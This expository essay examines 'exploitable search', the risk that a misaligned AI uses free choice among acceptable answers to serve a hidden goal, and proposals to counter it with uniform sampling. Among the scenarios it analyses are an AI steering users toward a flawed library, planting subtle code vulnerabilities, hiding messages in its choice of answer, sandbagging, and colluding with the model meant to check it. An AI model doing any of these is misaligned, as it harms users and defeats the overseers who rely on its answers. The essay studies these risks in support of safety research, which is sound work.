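# Defining the set of acceptable answers when an AI is required to choose among them uniformly

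## Why require an AI to choose uniformly among acceptable answers?

A uniform-sampling requirement is a proposed safeguard for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. When a task has many acceptable answers, the system must pick one at random, with each equally likely. A system that meets this requirement cannot steer its choice towards a goal of its own, because its information and goals do not affect the probability of any acceptable answer.

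Most open-ended work leaves a choice among acceptable answers. Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding assistant for a module that reads dates out of customer records, and the module would pass its tests with any of three existing software libraries, A, B and C. The verifier, meaning whatever person, test, program or model decides whether an answer is acceptable, has no reason to prefer one. Now suppose that the assistant is misaligned (it pursues a goal that its developers did not intend) and recommends C because it knows of an unreported security flaw in that library. One such recommendation does little damage, but if ten thousand programmers ask similar questions and the assistant recommends C every time, a great deal of software will have the same flaw, even though each answer was acceptable.

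The same thing can happen with research advice. An assistant that helps scientists decide which experiments to run first could give sensible suggestions every time and still, over months, steer the work away from a direction it would rather nobody explored. This danger is hypothetical so far. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has tested whether leading models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed case among four models. This result is reassuring about open sabotage, but it is weaker evidence about the library example, where no individual act is wrong and an investigator would have little to confirm.

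### The exploitable search problem

Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving named the exploitable search problem in *Unexploitable search* (May 2025). It arises when a task is underspecified and a misaligned system can pursue an objective across many queries while doing well on each. Pfau and Irving suggest that such a system, when writing code, might use its free choice to create weak points for later attacks or to leave hidden messages that a later copy of itself could read.

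Pfau and Irving's formal version starts from a set of possible queries *X* and a set of possible answers *Y*. A reward function *R* assigns every pair of query and answer a number between 0 and 1. In machine learning, reward is the score a system is trained to increase, and here it means the visible reward, which overseers can compute. An agent *A* takes a query *x* and returns an answer *A*(*x*). Since no efficient agent will find the best answer to every query, they average the agent's reward over some distribution of queries. Their benchmark is an agent *A*\* whose average is close to the best achievable. An acceptable solution to the problem must produce agents whose average reward is within a small tolerance ε of the benchmark's.

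The tolerance applies to an average, so an agent can spread the permitted loss evenly or concentrate it on a few queries. If *A*\* scores 1 everywhere and ε is 0.01, an agent may give up a hundredth of the reward on every query, a tenth on one query in ten, or all of it on one query in a hundred. A misaligned agent can therefore choose among exactly tied answers and also give some worse ones, as long as its average loss stays within ε.

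Pfau and Irving consider two goals that such an agent might have. It might want to maximise a secret reward function *S*, or it might want to communicate extra bits *z*, unrelated to the query, by encoding them in which answer it picks. A choice among three equally good answers can carry about 1.6 bits, and a choice among 1,024 can carry ten. UK AISI's alignment team expects the number of valid solutions to an open-ended task to grow exponentially with the length of the input, so the number of bits an agent could hide would grow roughly in proportion to that length.

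The hidden objective is the more worrying of the two, but it is awkward to reason about because nobody outside the system knows what *S* is. We can reason about the channel without knowing *S*. Pfau and Irving suggest that blocking the channel would "roughly" block the hidden objective as well. One way to see why is to let *z* stand for the agent's own goal. If the agent's answers carry no information about *z*, then it answers the same way whatever its goal is. The word "roughly" is needed because a system that always returned library C would transmit nothing, but C would still have the flaw.

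Some apparent examples of the problem can be solved without randomness. Pfau and Irving's first illustration was an adviser that gives sound suggestions on experiments but never mentions what the researchers have overlooked. A commenter on the post objected that this is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A judge able to recognise the oversight would score advice that points it out above advice that doesn't, so better scoring would deal with the problem. In the commenter's view, the central case is an answer that does well on everything anyone can check but also, very subtly, does something else, such as adding a vulnerability or rigging an experiment to give the wrong result.

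The reply under the post conceded part of this but maintained its position for two situations. In the first, the model can easily find a harmful answer, but nobody can easily find an explanation of the harm that a human judge would recognise. In the second, no single step is objectionable, and the damage comes from a combination of steps that no reviewer sees together. The library example fits the first situation until someone reports the flaw. The visible reward can then reflect the flaw, and C is no longer in the acceptable set.

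### Why not simply reward randomness?

Machine learning already has tools for making a system's behaviour more varied, and most of them increase entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. An assistant that always recommends C has an entropy of zero. One that recommends C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Choosing uniformly gives about 1.58 bits, the maximum for three options. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds an entropy bonus to the reward during training. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, train a model to produce each answer with a probability proportional to its reward, so a yes-or-no reward trains it to choose uniformly among the answers that get a yes.

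These methods would therefore already meet the requirement at their optimum, but Pfau and Irving see two obstacles. First, they expect the optimum to be computationally infeasible to reach in most cases, so its good properties are little evidence about a system that training has brought only partway there. Second, short of the optimum, entropy can rise without making the system safer. For example, an assistant that chooses each of ten variable names by coin flip adds ten bits of entropy to its code, but it can still recommend library C every time.

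In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, given a few weeks before the post, Pfau (2025) described the aim as something between full maximum entropy and unconstrained generation. Answers should look random to a limited class of tests that covers the differences that matter. He had in mind a two-player game to achieve this.

### The game between Alice and Bob

Pfau and Irving credit the idea of controlling entropy through a game to David "Davidad" Dalrymple. In the game, an AI system called Alice answers queries and plays against another AI system called Bob. The game is zero-sum, so one player's win is the other's loss.

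1. Bob sees the query and chooses a classifier, a rule that marks some answers as "evil" and clears the rest. He does not show it to Alice.
2. Alice gives an answer.
3. If Bob's classifier clears her answer, Alice wins.
4. If the classifier flags her answer, Bob has to produce another answer with a similar score that his classifier clears. He wins if he can do it, and otherwise Alice wins.

"Evil" is only a label here. Bob can apply it to whatever he likes, and nobody has to know what real harm would look like. The last move is a limited check on his accusations. He can object to Alice's answer only if an equally good alternative was available, so he can never punish her for something the task forced on her.

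In the example of the three libraries, suppose the reward is 1 for each of them and 0 for anything else, and Alice recommends only those three. If Bob flags only C, he catches Alice only when she recommends C. He does better by flagging both B and C, since he can still offer A as the alternative. He cannot flag all three, because he would have no alternative to offer. His best classifiers therefore leave exactly one library unflagged.

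| | Alice gives A | Alice gives B | Alice gives C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob clears only A | Alice wins | Bob wins | Bob wins |
| Bob clears only B | Bob wins | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| Bob clears only C | Bob wins | Bob wins | Alice wins |

Alice wants to give the answer that Bob has cleared, and Bob wants to clear one that she will not give. Suppose Alice recommends C half the time, and A and B a quarter of the time each. Once Bob learns this, he clears only A and wins three quarters of the games. In general, he clears her rarest answer and wins whenever she gives another. Alice therefore does best by making her rarest answer as common as possible, which with three answers means giving each a third of the time. Bob then wins two thirds of the games and can do no better. Bob should also choose uniformly. If he cleared one library more than a third of the time, Alice would name it every time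 and win more than a third of the games.

So both players choose uniformly, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes their strategies a Nash equilibrium. Pfau and Irving state that, for a yes-or-no reward and players with unlimited computing power, the only equilibrium has Bob choosing uniformly among classifiers that each single out one high-reward answer, and Alice choosing uniformly from the whole high-reward set. (The singled-out answer must be the one Bob clears. If he flagged only that answer, he could do better by flagging more, and their proof sketch, which puts Alice's chance of winning at one divided by the size of the set, fits this reading.) The hidden objective is not part of the game, yet an Alice who favors C loses games by doing so. With a further assumption about how good and bad answers lie near each other, Pfau and Irving also conclude that at least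 half of Alice's answers will be harmless.

They acknowledge that this "leaves much to be desired". The equilibrium is the same uniform distribution that ideal entropy training would reach, and a player with limited computing power may not find it either. The incentive to randomize also weakens as the number of acceptable answers grows. With three acceptable answers, Alice wins a third of her games at equilibrium and none if she always says C, so she has a strong incentive to stop. With a million, always giving the same answer lowers her chance of winning by only one in a million. Real training reaches equilibria only approximately, and if it is off by more than a millionth, the game as stated no longer rules out complete exploitation.

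The proposal's success therefore depends largely on giving Bob a smaller and better set of classifiers, which Pfau and Irving suggest defining with short prompts. A prompt such as "use library A" makes some answers more probable and others less, according to a base model (a language model before any training to follow instructions). Bob's classifier flags the answers that his prompt makes less probable. In the date example, such prompts divide the many possible programs into a few groups by library, so Alice again incurs a large penalty for a bias towards C. These classifiers ignore arbitrary differences, such as a particular scrambling of variable names, because no short prompt describes them. If prompts can express every property relevant to safety in a length that grows only logarithmically with the answer's length, Pfau and Irving expect training to converge exponentially faster than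 with an entropy bonus on individual tokens (the fragments of text that a language model produces one at a time).

This step introduces new problems. If Alice and Bob share a misaligned goal, they might collude, with Bob avoiding the classifiers that would catch her. The commenter who raised sandbagging also pointed out that prompts able to pick out harmful answers can presumably pick out harmless ones too. Bob could then flag everything harmless, which would give a well-behaved Alice a reason to misbehave some of the time. The reply under the post was that harmless answers should far outnumber harmful ones, so an Alice who is always harmless is already close to uniform and gives Bob little to exploit. The commenter objected that this relies on uniformity over all acceptable answers, which the restricted stock of classifiers was supposed to make unnecessary. The objection seems right about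 the prompts, because nothing in the rules of the game makes Bob's stock reflect the proportions of the acceptable set.

### The gap in debate-based safety cases

Pfau and Irving came to the problem from work on debate, a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judge decides who is right, and the decision supplies the reward. The hope is that honesty becomes the winning strategy. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and it has four main claims:

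- training has brought the agent close to an equilibrium of the debate game;
- at such an equilibrium the agent makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases;
- continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a fixed bound;
- errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

All four claims concern mistakes, and Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. Debates on whether libraries A, B and C can handle the records all correctly end with a yes. Debate can remove false answers from the set, but it does not control which of the true ones the agent picks. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, saying that other methods may be needed to catch "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful errors" and that they are working on unexploitable search for this purpose. They also list subtle sabotage over long periods, through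 statements that mislead without being false, among the considerations that could defeat their argument.

The gap matters most in low-stakes settings, a term from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In these settings, a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Buhl and colleagues formalise this by letting ρ be the largest loss that any single decision can cause, and *k* the number of decisions the system makes before it is next retrained. Stakes are low when ρ*k* is small compared with everything at risk. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with an aligned system, then grows no faster than ρ*k*√*T*. Each bad decision does little damage and retraining corrects the behaviour, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

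That reasoning holds only if the objective measures the harm. Libraries A and C earn the same visible reward, so retraining has nothing to correct, and the loss from exploited free choice can grow in proportion to *T* rather than its square root. Over ten thousand decisions, the difference is a factor of a hundred. Low stakes limit the harm each decision can do, but they also encourage developers to let the system make a great many decisions. Pfau and Irving think the problem is less of a separate concern when stakes are high, since any method that could rule out every single harmful answer would also deal with harmful patterns.

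Buhl and colleagues do include some protection. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, runs for perhaps twelve hours, sends back something like a research paper, and then loses everything when the developers reset the machines. This makes it hard for one run to build on another, but it does not help much against a constant preference, because copies of the same model can favour the same library without messages or memory. Buhl and colleagues concede a similar point, that separate runs might coordinate simply because they share an underlying system.

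### What the institute asks for, and what has followed

The alignment team's research agenda of May 2025 contained two requests on the subject. One was theoretical, to formalise the notion of unexploitable search. The other was to test candidate methods on datasets that pair a task with a hidden adversarial objective. Three months later UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* broke the empirical work into four questions, under the heading of new questions on which the institute knew of no prior work:

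- a protocol in which a red team tries to exploit free choice and a blue team tries to prevent it;
- tests of GFlowNets, maximum-entropy training, games that reward diversity, and training that penalises departure from a reference distribution;
- a training loop in which the blue side learns to defeat an inspector and the red side keeps repairing it;
- a simple benchmark task on which failures of this kind would show up.

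Pfau and Irving had promised to describe an evaluation protocol and datasets "soon". The discussion under their post outlines an experiment to test the method. Researchers would first train a model to imitate code with vulnerabilities, and then train it on the game. It would be good evidence for the method if the rate of vulnerable code returned to its original level after a number of training steps roughly proportional to the number of bad examples.

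No published experiment of that kind seems to exist as of October 2026, nor any extension of the game, nor the promised protocol, so the case for uniform choice still consists of an argument about an idealised game. Money for alignment research has been available in the meantime. The institute's grant fund, the Alignment Project, made its first sixty awards in February 2026 and put its total funding at £27 million. The three projects that UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes deal with other problems: an AI system designed to have little agency of its own, the economics of incentives and information, and more predictable training. The institute then expected to open another round in the summer, but by August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

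That argument takes the acceptable set as given. Bob's equilibrium strategy is a list of classifiers, one for each high-reward answer, so he must be able to list those answers. Alice must be able to give each of them with equal probability, including ones she would not otherwise have thought of. The reward must be a correct yes-or-no judgment that both players interpret the same way. These conditions are easy to meet when the acceptable answers are three date libraries. But a request for a research plan or a few hundred lines of code has more acceptable answers than anyone could list, and people may disagree about which answers are acceptable.

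## How much protection does uniform sampling give, and how does it depend on the set?

When an AI chooses uniformly, the chance that its answer serves a given hidden objective equals the harmful share, the fraction of the acceptable set that serves that objective. Each of the *n* answers in the set has probability 1/*n*, so if *m* of them serve the objective, the chance is *m*/*n*. If the set has three libraries and only library C is flawed, the chance of recommending C is one in three. An assistant that answers ten thousand programmers would then recommend C about 3,300 times, whereas one that could choose freely could recommend it every time.

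Uniform sampling stops the AI from adding to the harm, but it doesn't remove harmful answers already in the set. If a thousand libraries passed the tests and only library C had the flaw, the AI would choose C about ten times in ten thousand. If the set contained only libraries A, B and C, and all three had unreported flaws, choosing among them at random would give no protection. Whoever defines the acceptable set also determines how much protection uniform sampling gives, usually without knowing how much that is.

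The same formula holds for every hidden objective, so nobody has to guess which one the AI has. Protection is also stronger against plans that need several answers to fit together. Suppose an attack works only if five modules each contain one piece of it, and a tenth of the acceptable versions of each module contain the right piece. Independent uniform draws would complete the attack once in 100,000 attempts on average, while an AI choosing freely could complete it every time.

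### How far can the choice depart from uniform?

The choice does not have to be exactly uniform to give some protection. If none of the *n* acceptable answers is more than *c* times as likely as it would be under uniform sampling, the *m* harmful ones among them have a total probability of at most *c* × *m*/*n*, which is *c* times their share of the set. For example, if one acceptable answer in a thousand is harmful and *c* is 10, the AI gives a harmful answer at most 1% of the time.

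This cap restricts only over-weighting. If an AI left out half of the acceptable answers and chose uniformly among the rest, *c* would be 2. Even if every omitted answer was harmless, the chance of harm would only double. This tolerance for omissions is useful because an AI is unlikely to think of every acceptable answer to an open-ended request.

How uneven the choice can be depends on how rare the harmful answers are. With three libraries, a *c* of 3 allows the assistant to recommend C every time, so choices from a small set need to be close to uniform. Choices from a large set with few harmful answers can be much more uneven.

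High entropy does not give the same guarantee as uniform sampling. Suppose an AI chooses among 1,024 answers, one of them harmful. It gives the harmful answer 10% of the time and spreads the other 90% evenly over the rest. Its entropy is about 9.5 bits out of a possible 10, which looks nearly uniform, but it gives the harmful answer about a hundred times as often as it would under uniform sampling. Entropy is an average over the whole distribution, so one heavily favored answer barely changes it.

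### Are at least half of the answers harmless?

Overseers will rarely know what share of a real acceptable set is harmful, so *Unexploitable search* relies on an assumption about it. Pfau and Irving start with what they call a weak goal, reducing the probability of a bad output to one half. To reach it, they make the symmetric solutions assumption, that every bad output has a good one near it that scores about as well. They have in mind bad answers that would be good except for a subtle flaw, which someone could remove without lowering the score much. Since Alice chooses uniformly from the high-reward answers, they conclude that at least half of her outputs are good. They leave "near" undefined and say that a finer analysis would have to formalize it.

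The conclusion follows if each bad answer has a good answer of its own, because then there are at least as many good answers as bad ones. But the assumption as worded allows many bad answers to share one good neighbor. Suppose the acceptable set contains one sound program and nine variants of it, each with a different flaw that the verifier misses. The assumption holds because every variant is close to the sound program and has the same score, but if Alice chooses uniformly, she gives a flawed program 90% of the time.

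Counting neighbors gives a valid bound. Suppose each bad answer has at least *a* good neighbors in the set, and each good answer has at most *b* bad ones. The number of neighboring pairs with one good and one bad answer is then at least *a* times the number of bad answers and at most *b* times the number of good answers, so bad answers make up at most *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the set. With one-to-one pairing, *a* and *b* are both 1 and the bound is one half. In the example above, *a* = 1 and *b* = 9, so the bound is 90%. To guarantee that bad answers make up 1% or less of the set, *a* would have to be at least 99 times *b*.

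Software could easily have a large *b*, because flaws combine. If a program has twenty places where the verifier would miss a flaw, it has one sound version and more than a million flawed ones. This is an extreme case, since it assumes that the verifier also misses every combination of flaws. Harmless variety does not improve the ratio. If a programmer can name the variables in a hundred ways, the numbers of sound and flawed versions are both multiplied by a hundred.

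### Could the game make a well-behaved AI worse?

The commenter on *Unexploitable search* who pointed out that Bob could flag harmless answers also concluded that this could lead an Alice who would otherwise have behaved well to give harmful answers half the time.

In a small version of the game, suppose Bob has only two classifiers, one that flags every harmful answer and one that flags every harmless answer. If Alice always gives harmless answers, Bob flags the harmless ones, offers a harmful alternative with the same score, and wins every time. Her best strategy is to give harmful answers exactly half the time, even if only one acceptable answer in a million is harmful. The commenter saw no way to reduce the incentive to misbehave from about half the time to near zero, and thought the proposal failed for this reason.

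Pfau replied that harmless answers should far outnumber harmful ones in the set, and he conceded that stressing the symmetric solutions assumption had obscured this point. Neither he nor the commenter had a measurement of the harmful share for any task.

He also argued that Bob prefers fine-grained classifiers. Suppose Bob's prompts divide the acceptable answers into a hundred kinds, 99 of them harmless and one harmful. Bob can clear a single kind, chosen at random, so that Alice wins only one game in a hundred. Her best strategy is to give each kind 1% of the time, which lowers the probability of a harmful answer from 50% to 1%. Bob has no reason to return to his two broad classifiers, because clearing all the harmless kinds would let an Alice who plays this way win 99% of the games. Pfau suggested as a heuristic that the game would limit the probability of serving any one secret goal to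 the game's value, which is Alice's chance of winning when both players play their best. This requires that her possible secret goals be hard to serve together without losing visible reward.

The hundred kinds help only because nearly all of them are harmless. If the prompts distinguished 99 kinds of flaw and one kind of sound program, the same equilibrium would produce flawed programs 99% of the time. Pfau answered that only a small share of the properties that prompts can describe are relevant to safety, and that an answer with many harmful properties at once would be visibly bad.

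He then separated three safety targets, from weakest to strongest:

- **No mode collapse.** Mode collapse is a trained model's habit of giving the same few answers over and over. Avoiding it would mean, for example, that the AI's suggestions cover almost all the experiments that follow from reasonable starting points.
- **Low correlation over side objectives.** Every program might contain some vulnerability, but the AI would find it hard to choose vulnerabilities that all serve one purpose.
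- **Low total probability of harm.** The AI would rarely serve any harmful objective at all.

Pfau thought that the first two were not too hard. The third needs many classifiers that approve only harmless answers, and he doubted that prompts would produce them for backdoors in code. He acknowledged that this was essentially the commenter's point. Nobody has shown that the game would make flawed answers rare for code. It might still make the flaws unrelated to each other, so that an attacker could not use one method against ten thousand systems. That would help against coordinated sabotage, but the owners of those systems would still have flawed software.

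### What counts as one answer?

The game's result depended on how finely Bob's prompts divided the set. The same difficulty arises without a game, because "every answer equally likely" has no definite meaning until someone decides when two answers count as the same.

Suppose the verifier accepts two designs for the date module, one sound and one flawed. The sound design can be written in 10 acceptable ways and the flawed one in 1,000, differing only in variable names, comments and layout. If the AI chooses uniformly among the 1,010 texts, it gives the flawed design about 99% of the time, compared with 50% if it chooses uniformly among designs.

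Numbers this lopsided are likely in practice because the number of spellings grows exponentially with the number of small choices. A design with ten two-way choices of name or layout has about a thousand spellings, and a design with twenty has about a million. Uniform choice among texts therefore favors whichever design allows more trivial variation, often the longer one. If the verifier ignores comments, most acceptable texts will be as long as the limit allows and full of pointless comments.

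Rewarding entropy over tokens has the same defect. The entropy of a text is the entropy of the choice of design plus the average entropy of the spelling once the design is fixed. Suppose two assistants choose spellings at random. The first picks each design half the time, which gives 1 bit for the design and on average 6.6 bits for the spelling. The second always picks the flawed design, which gives no bits for the design and almost 10 for the spelling. An entropy bonus would reward the second assistant more, although its modules are always flawed. Pfau and Irving's warning about variable names is an example, since random names increase the entropy of the spelling without changing the entropy of the design.

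Requiring uniformity over designs alone also leaves room for hidden messages, because the AI can still choose the spelling. A choice among 1,000 spellings can carry about ten bits. One solution is to draw the design uniformly and then draw the spelling uniformly within that design. Another is to have a trusted program rewrite names, comments and layout in a standard form before anyone uses the code. Both solutions require some way to sort the acceptable texts into designs.

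### Grouping answers by meaning

Researchers already sort answers this way to estimate how certain a language model is. In semantic clustering, they sample several answers to a question and group those with the same meaning. If nearly all the answers fall into one group, the model is probably sure of its answer. Researchers commonly put two answers in the same group if each entails the other.

Such methods assume that "means the same as" is a yes-or-no relation that is symmetric and transitive (if the first answer matches the second and the second matches the third, then the first matches the third). *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that these properties let the relation divide the answers into separate classes. Without them, "uniform over groups" is not well defined. These assumptions are reasonable for one-word answers but doubtful for research plans. A series of small changes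 can turn a drug trial into a survey, with no obvious step at which to draw a boundary. Grouping programs often compare each new answer with a single representative of each existing group. This always yields separate groups, but they may depend on the order in which the answers arrive.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between splitting one answer into several groups and merging different answers into one group. Both errors distort confidence scores in uncertainty research, but they would affect a uniform-sampling requirement differently. Splitting gives a design extra shares. If the method splits a flawed design into three groups and there is one sound design, the flawed design comes up 75% of the time. Merging is more dangerous because a rule about groups does not control the choice within a group. If A and C are in one group and B is in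 another, the first group gets half of the draws, and the AI can give C in all of them. A random draw within the group would prevent this, but how often C comes up would again depend on the number of spellings.

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured how common these errors are, using 131 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and a person sorted the answers by meaning. On questions where the person found more than one group, two entailment methods agreed with the person on 84% and 85% of pairs. Where the person found only one group, the method that used a language model as judge agreed on 80% of pairs, so it separated a fifth of the pairs that the person considered equivalent.

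*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports a better result from its audit, in which an entailment model was 94% accurate on short factual answers. Most of the model's errors came from treating wordy refusals to answer as different when they meant the same thing. Both tests used answers of a sentence or less, and accuracy could be much lower on a research plan or a long program.

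A difference in length alone can cause equivalent answers to be split. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) reports that entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." General-purpose sentence encoders, which turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists, had the opposite problem. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in a correct answer, so that the two versions contradicted each other, the encoders still gave them an average similarity of 0.91.

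Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement encoder that takes the question into account, and it improved existing uncertainty methods in 120 of 126 test settings. They built its training data on the assumption that all correct answers to a question belong to the same class. This makes sense when a question has one correct answer, such as the capital of France. But for a task with many acceptable answers, it would teach the encoder to treat libraries A, B and C as one answer, while a uniform-sampling requirement needs them to be counted separately.

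### Grouping programs by what they do

For programs, a more exact standard is functional equivalence, which means that two programs give the same output for every possible input. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) uses this standard to address program aliasing, where a model's probability is spread over many implementations that do the same thing. Treating those implementations as one answer would deal with the problem of variable names.

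Functional equivalence is undecidable, so no procedure can determine for every pair of programs whether the two are equivalent. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) therefore treats two programs as equivalent if they give identical outputs on a finite list of test inputs. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, replace concrete inputs with symbols and compare the conditions each program places on them, but they too have to stop the comparison at some bound.

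Programs that pass the same tests can still behave differently. Allamanis and Yin (2025), in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, had a language model read two programs and search for an input on which they behave differently. The search found a difference from the reference solution for 24% of the generated programs that had passed a benchmark's unit tests, or 18.7% after correcting for differences that should not have counted. The method cannot prove that two programs are equivalent, so it may have missed other differences.

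A language model can also judge equivalence directly. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) first tried entailment models made for ordinary text, but these put most of the code samples into a single group. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether two programs would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs. Checked against the results of running the code, its judgments had a precision of 93% to 97%, so about 3% to 7% of the pairs it called equivalent were not. Precision does not count equivalent pairs that the judge wrongly separated. The programs tested were ordinary attempts at programming problems, whereas a misaligned system could look for pairs that the judge gets wrong.

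Even with perfect accuracy, uniform sampling would give no protection if the verifier accepted programs that give the expected outputs on a list of tests and the developers grouped programs by their outputs on the same tests. Every acceptable program would fall into one group, so choosing uniformly among groups would not restrict which program the assistant picks. For example, the date modules built on A, B and C all read the customer records correctly, so this grouping would leave the assistant free to use C every time.

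This happens because the method has a different purpose. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) treats a large group as a sign of correctness, so it relies on correct programs gathering in one group. A safeguard against exploitable search has to divide the correct programs further. More tests would separate C from A and B only if one of the tests triggered the unreported flaw, so the grouping has to use features other than output, such as which libraries a program imports, which files it opens or which network connections it makes.

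### Who chooses the grouping?

Choosing those features requires judging which differences matter, which depends on what the program is for. In an example from Allamanis and Yin, two programs count how often a phrase appears in a text, ignoring capitalization. The programs disagree on certain Greek words because one converts the whole text to lower case at once and the other converts each letter separately. This difference might be irrelevant in a student exercise but important in software that a company uses in several countries. Allamanis and Yin make similar decisions in their own experiment, such as treating all error conditions as equivalent, whatever the message. That is sensible for their benchmark, but it would group a program whose error messages reveal passwords with one whose messages do not.

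At present the developers of each method make these decisions, sometimes by setting a single number. McCabe and colleagues also tested grouping by distance between sentence encodings. On questions with more than one group, agreement with the human fell from 82% to 66% as they raised the distance threshold from 0.05 to 0.15. In the game between Alice and Bob, the grouping determines what Alice has to randomize over, and it depends on which prompts Bob may use and on the base model behind his classifiers.

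The AI that answers the query should not decide which answers count as distinct. It could count trivial variants of a flawed design as separate answers, or group the flawed design with a popular sound one, and still follow the uniform rule exactly. Using a second AI as the judge would create the same risk if it shared the first AI's goal.

Overseers could instead apply the cap on over-weighting to several groupings at once, for example by library, by algorithm and by network access. Harmful answers that formed a group of their own under any of these would then be rare, even if nobody knew they were harmful. This would not protect against harmful answers that shared a group with harmless ones in every grouping. Overseers would also need many samples to check the cap. Under a simple model in which some groups are much more common than others, McCabe and colleagues expect ten samples to miss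 at least one group whenever there are more than four groups.

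## Can anyone sample uniformly from a set that can be recognised but not listed?

Listing the acceptable answers, recognising them and sampling uniformly from them are three different abilities. Anyone who can list all *n* answers can also sample uniformly, by numbering them and picking a random number from 1 to *n*. Recognising answers is a weaker ability than listing them, and in most open-ended work it is the only one of the two available. For example, a verifier that runs a date module's tests can check any program in seconds, but it doesn't produce programs or show how many others would pass.

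Computer scientists have studied uniform sampling for decades, mostly with logical formulas instead of programs and a recognizer that makes no mistakes. They have several methods, but each needs a great deal of computation on some kinds of set.

### Rejection sampling

The simplest method is rejection sampling, which starts from a larger set that is easy to draw from, such as all texts up to some length. The sampler draws a candidate uniformly at random, keeps it if the verifier accepts it, and otherwise draws again. Every acceptable answer is equally likely to be drawn, so the one it keeps is a uniform draw from the acceptable set.

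If a fraction *a* of the candidates is acceptable, finding one takes 1/*a* tries on average, or ten tries if a tenth are acceptable. But the fraction is often tiny. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues, 2025) mentions JHipster, a program with 45 features and 26,256 valid configurations. If each feature is an on-off switch, there are about 35 trillion combinations, and rejection sampling needs about 1.3 billion tries for each valid one. The method is hopeless for computer code, because random characters almost never form a working program.

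Letting a language model propose the candidates saves work, since many of its proposals will be acceptable, but the proposals are no longer uniform and the verifier does not correct this. Suppose a model proposes library A 12% of the time, B 8%, C 60%, and something unacceptable 20%. After the verifier removes the unacceptable proposals, the shares are 15%, 10% and 75%. C is still five times as likely as A, as it was before the filtering. The result is the model's own distribution restricted to the acceptable set. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that this restricted distribution is far from uniform even on simple tasks such as producing random digits.

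Overseers who know the model's probabilities can correct for them by discarding common answers more often. In the example, they would keep every B, two thirds of the As and two fifteenths of the Cs. Each library is then kept in 8% of tries, so the choice is uniform and takes about four tries per answer. The number of tries depends on the rarest acceptable answer. If the model proposes that answer only once in a billion tries, the overseers have to discard nearly everything else to match it, and an answer that the model never proposes stays missing. They could leave out the rarest answers with limited damage, but a misaligned model could make the harmless answers the rare ones. The probabilities may also be hard to obtain, because a model that reasons before it answers can reach the same answer by many routes, and the answer's probability is the sum over all of them.

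### Sampling by counting

Another method builds the answer step by step without discarding anything. At each step, it chooses among the possible continuations in proportion to the number of acceptable answers each one can lead to.

Suppose the first step goes left or right, with three acceptable answers on the left and one on the right. The left side splits again, with two answers on its left and one on its right, and the pair splits once more. Flipping a fair coin at every fork would pick the lone right-hand answer from the first fork half the time. The counting method goes left three quarters of the time at the first fork and two thirds of the time at the next.

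| Path to the answer | Fair coin at each fork | In proportion to the counts |
|---|---|---|
| left, left, left | 1/8 | 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| left, left, right | 1/8 | 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| left, right | 1/4 | 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 |
| right | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Rubinfeld and Dour (2026) give the general proof in *Lecture 11*, from a course on randomness and computation. When the probabilities along a path are multiplied, each intermediate count appears once as a numerator and once, at the next fork, as a denominator. These counts cancel, leaving one divided by the total number of acceptable answers. A branch with no acceptable answers behind it has probability zero, so the method never reaches a dead end.

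Language models also build answers step by step, one token at a time. To choose uniformly, a model would have to give each possible next token a probability proportional to the number of acceptable completions that begin with it. For the date module, this means knowing how many acceptable programs start by importing library A, how many start by importing C, and so on for every later token. Nobody knows these numbers. (For uniformity over designs, the model would have to count designs instead of texts.)

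Estimated counts can replace exact ones, but their errors multiply with each step. If every count is within 1% of the truth, an answer that takes 1,000 steps could still come up almost 500 million times as often as it should. Rubinfeld and Dour show that, for answers of *d* steps, if each count is off by at most a fraction ε/(2*d*), no answer is more than 1/(1 − ε) times as likely as under uniform sampling. With 1,000 steps and ε = 0.1, each count has to be accurate to 0.005%, and no answer is then more than about 1.11 times as likely as it should be, which is close enough to uniform for this purpose.

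### How hard is the counting?

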